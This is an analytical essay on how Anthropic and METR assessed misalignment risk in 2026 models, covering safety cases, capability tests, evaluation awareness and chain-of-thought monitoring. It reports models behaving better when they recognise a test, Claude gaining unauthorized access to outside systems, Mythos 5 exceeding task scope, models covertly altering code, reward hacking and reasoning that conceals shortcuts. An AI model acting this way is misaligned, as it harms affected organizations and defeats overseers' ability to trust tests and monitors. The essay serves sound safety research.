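Interpretability tools can't yet rule out hidden dangerous goals, so companies combine several kinds of incomplete evidence to decide whether to use and release their models. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Anthropic counts a harm as catastrophic if it is as severe as a threat to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems.

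### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The operator writes it, and outsiders look for flaws in it. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The main claim of a safety case depends on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For a beam, these might concern the heaviest load, the quality of the steel and the conditions for using the formula. A critic can show that one of the smaller claims is false, or that they could all be true and the beam could still fail, perhaps because nobody considered a fire.

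*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first attempt to argue that its models pose low risk from misalignment, and was practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, which gave the argument something like a domain of validity.

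The company's rating has risen as its models have become more capable.

| Date | Strongest models covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2 | Low |

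When Anthropic gave the April rating, it warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. In August it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but chose the higher rating.

### Eight claims and three arguments

The August report divides the case into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's analysis has considered the right threats, and another covers models that someone has deliberately made misaligned. The other six form three arguments.

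First, Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

Another argument is that the models behave well. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and little from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers hidden, severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere very unlikely, for four reasons:

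- Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to cause trouble makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The processes that produced these particular models make it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of alignment tests make it unlikely.

Anthropic's last argument is that its safeguards would catch problems. It thinks they would likely prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts, but would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if a model were misaligned in every context and no one knew.

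| Argument | Main evidence | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The models are not capable enough | Capability tests and progress from earlier models | A direct measurement while models fail the tests, and a trend extrapolation once they pass |
| The models behave well | Misbehavior in tests and experience with earlier models | Close to a weather-style forecast for common misbehavior, but an extrapolation for catastrophes |
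| Safeguards would catch trouble | How well monitoring detects known misbehavior | Close to a weather-style forecast for familiar cases, but an extrapolation for a model that hides |

None of these is an engineering-style calculation. No one can check the main claim the way a weather service checks a forecast, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. A year without one would be consistent with both a low risk and a fairly high one.

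The four reasons for expecting good behavior also overlap. Anthropic judged its earlier models partly by the same kinds of test it uses on new ones, so a weakness in those tests would undermine two of the reasons. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and each reason is three times as likely to hold if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. Together, the four reasons would lower that chance to 0.3% if they were independent, but only to 7.7% if they all repeated the same evidence.

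### METR agrees, for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

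METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could judge the reasoning but had little chance to discover facts that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Later reviewers should have more information. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The company gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, but it can still redact confidential details, which it says it does to avoid helping competitors.

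Other disclosures support METR's doubts about safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report describes a case of unrestricted agents running without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Those filters guard against misuse by people, a different threat, but the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. An estimate of how well a safeguard works should therefore include the chance that it is switched off.

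### When a model passes the hardest tests

METR's agreement depended mostly on limited capabilities, so the evidence for those limits matters. The best evidence is that a model clearly fails tasks much easier than the dangerous one. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it could still use its own measurement of the model's time horizon.

By June this had become much harder. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) describes a quick attempt to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some based on research and development. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research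 task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks. An engineer who puts every weight in the laboratory on a beam without breaking it has the same problem, because the test shows only that the beam can hold at least that much.

METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the errors it had seen, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The conclusion was reasonable, but it now rested largely on extrapolating a trend and on what the company said about its own model, rather than on failed tests as before.

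METR's statement also depends on the words "fully and reliably". METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. A model can therefore complete some projects of that length while METR's statement remains true.

In September, METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied even more on the developer. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what was known about earlier models. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. An outsider who doesn't choose the tests may not know what they leave out, even if the reported scores are accurate.

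Anthropic had the same difficulty with its separate claim about automated research. In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research, but METR's May 2026 review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be useful, and it rated the risk as low less confidently, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR then examined extensive internal data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

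As capabilities grow, a claim of low risk depends more on the arguments that the model lacks dangerous goals and that monitoring would catch it, and these arguments may get weaker at the same time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it could carry out a catastrophe and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If a later model is certainly capable enough, the risk rises to 1%. But that model may also be better at avoiding notice, and if monitoring would miss the attempt 80% of the time, the risk is 4%, or 40 times the original figure.

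### A system that may recognize the test

A language model receives its test as input, so anything in the input that reveals that it is a test can change the model's answer. By contrast, a beam bends the same way in a laboratory as in a building, and forecasting the weather doesn't change it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.1%. Running three million queries would make that estimate very precise, but it would still be a tenth of the rate in ordinary conversations.

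*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt of a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, no added line | Runs with a shortcut, line added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
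| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer that openly labelled its tests would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of almost five, compared with the unlabelled version. Even the 34% rate without the label may be too low, since the model could have recognized some honeypots without help. On the other hand, the label may work partly as a reminder to behave well. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

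The same model cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw, and peralice thinks it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, much of the improvement in its honeypot score was due to the kind of test.

Other evidence suggests that a model's beliefs about a test affect its behavior. *Why do models task game* reports experiments on why models pursue a high score at the expense of what the user wanted. DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success all had a causal effect on whether it did this.

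A model's output may not show that it has recognized a test, so researchers also look for internal signs of recognition. They can suppress features that become active during tests and check whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behavior became more common in some tests, which suggests that recognizing the tests had reduced misbehavior. Unchanged behavior would have been reassuring only if the researchers had suppressed every relevant feature. They could have missed some, because circuit tracing has shown that features are often narrower than their labels suggest. Suppressing features can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways.

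Evaluation awareness can also undermine an inability claim, because a model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills could deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers this possibility when assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Anthropic lists four limitations of its August argument, one of which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

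### Simulations connected to the real world

A model can also treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

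The lack of an internet connection should have been the most dependable part of the arrangement. A computer without one can't attack anyone over the internet, whatever the model tries to do, and engineers can check this without understanding the model. But the isolation failed through human error, as the bridge in Miami did.

Anthropic also had difficulty finding the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, although both could share a weakness.

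People disagree about what the incidents mean. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed cases in which Claude hacked outsiders to the configuration mistake, and did not regard them as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin publicly raised the letter and that Dario Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. The configuration mistake and misaligned goals may both partly explain the incidents, since the mistake made the harm possible but Claude still chose the actions.

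In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 35%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ordinary users would see a much lower rate, because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards and set a task that involved breaking into a network. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests.

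These results show that Anthropic's models sometimes misbehave in the kind of setting where mistakes can do serious harm. They don't directly contradict the company's claims, because it argued only that known misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In experiments simulating high-stakes work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also observed leading models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions. Such case studies show that a behavior can happen, but not how often it would happen in use.

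### A penalty that changed the measurements

Monitors can read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, calls this approach promising because models were learning to game their tasks in ways that were increasingly hard to detect from the results alone. METR's June progress report also relies on this kind of monitoring, which METR thought was adequate for current models because their written reasoning would reveal misbehavior.

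This works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not produce a released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage of Google's safety report that contains these details.

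During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that usually indicate shortcuts increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a certain amount of work at the start, and that actual shortcuts also increased by 26%. Its reasoning would have left out 112 of the original 1,000. By the end, the model would have taken 1,260 shortcuts in the same amount of work, and its reasoning would have left out about 459. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that relied on how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have shown a large improvement.

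Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning no longer affected the penalty. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training a model not to produce reasoning that developers dislike can make its reasoning understate its misbehavior. This can also happen when training doesn't specifically target the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version during training, produced a model that cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The researchers had not expected this.

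Developers may also not know at release how far to trust a model's reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report also disclosed that grading had put pressure on its models' written reasoning, which he thinks happened "quite a lot". The effect on Claude could be much larger or smaller than in Google's small run. But clean reasoning from a model that has been under this pressure is weaker evidence in both alignment tests and monitoring, which somewhat weakens two of the three arguments for Anthropic's claim.

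### What would change the verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes conditions that would change the company's assessment, using two hypothetical extremes. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, the models would be very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, such a contribution would be "highly plausible". Its likelihood would then depend on how often the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

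Anthropic has since moved somewhat closer to the second extreme. By October 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI development tasks, under human supervision. Calvin listed this among his criticisms, while Amodei considered it ordinary business. Anthropic says what matters is how closely people supervise that work, and outsiders could not observe the supervision before METR's team gained access.

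The limitations in the August report suggest other evidence that should raise the risk rating. Anthropic says that evaluation awareness could be more widespread, covert capabilities could be stronger than it believed, abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first three would be hard to detect with the tests that the rating depends on, so a developer can learn more from experiments that check the tests themselves, such as blind audits.

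METR relies most on evidence about capability. Its agreement that the risk was low would lose its main support if a new model could carry out long projects unaided, even if that model behaved perfectly in every test. After testing Mythos 5, METR said that a more confident judgment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. It would need to develop harder tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone.

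The verdicts in the August report and METR's October review apply to the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. They don't cover Fable 5.2, the model that reacted strongly to one line about a benchmark, because it came out in November.
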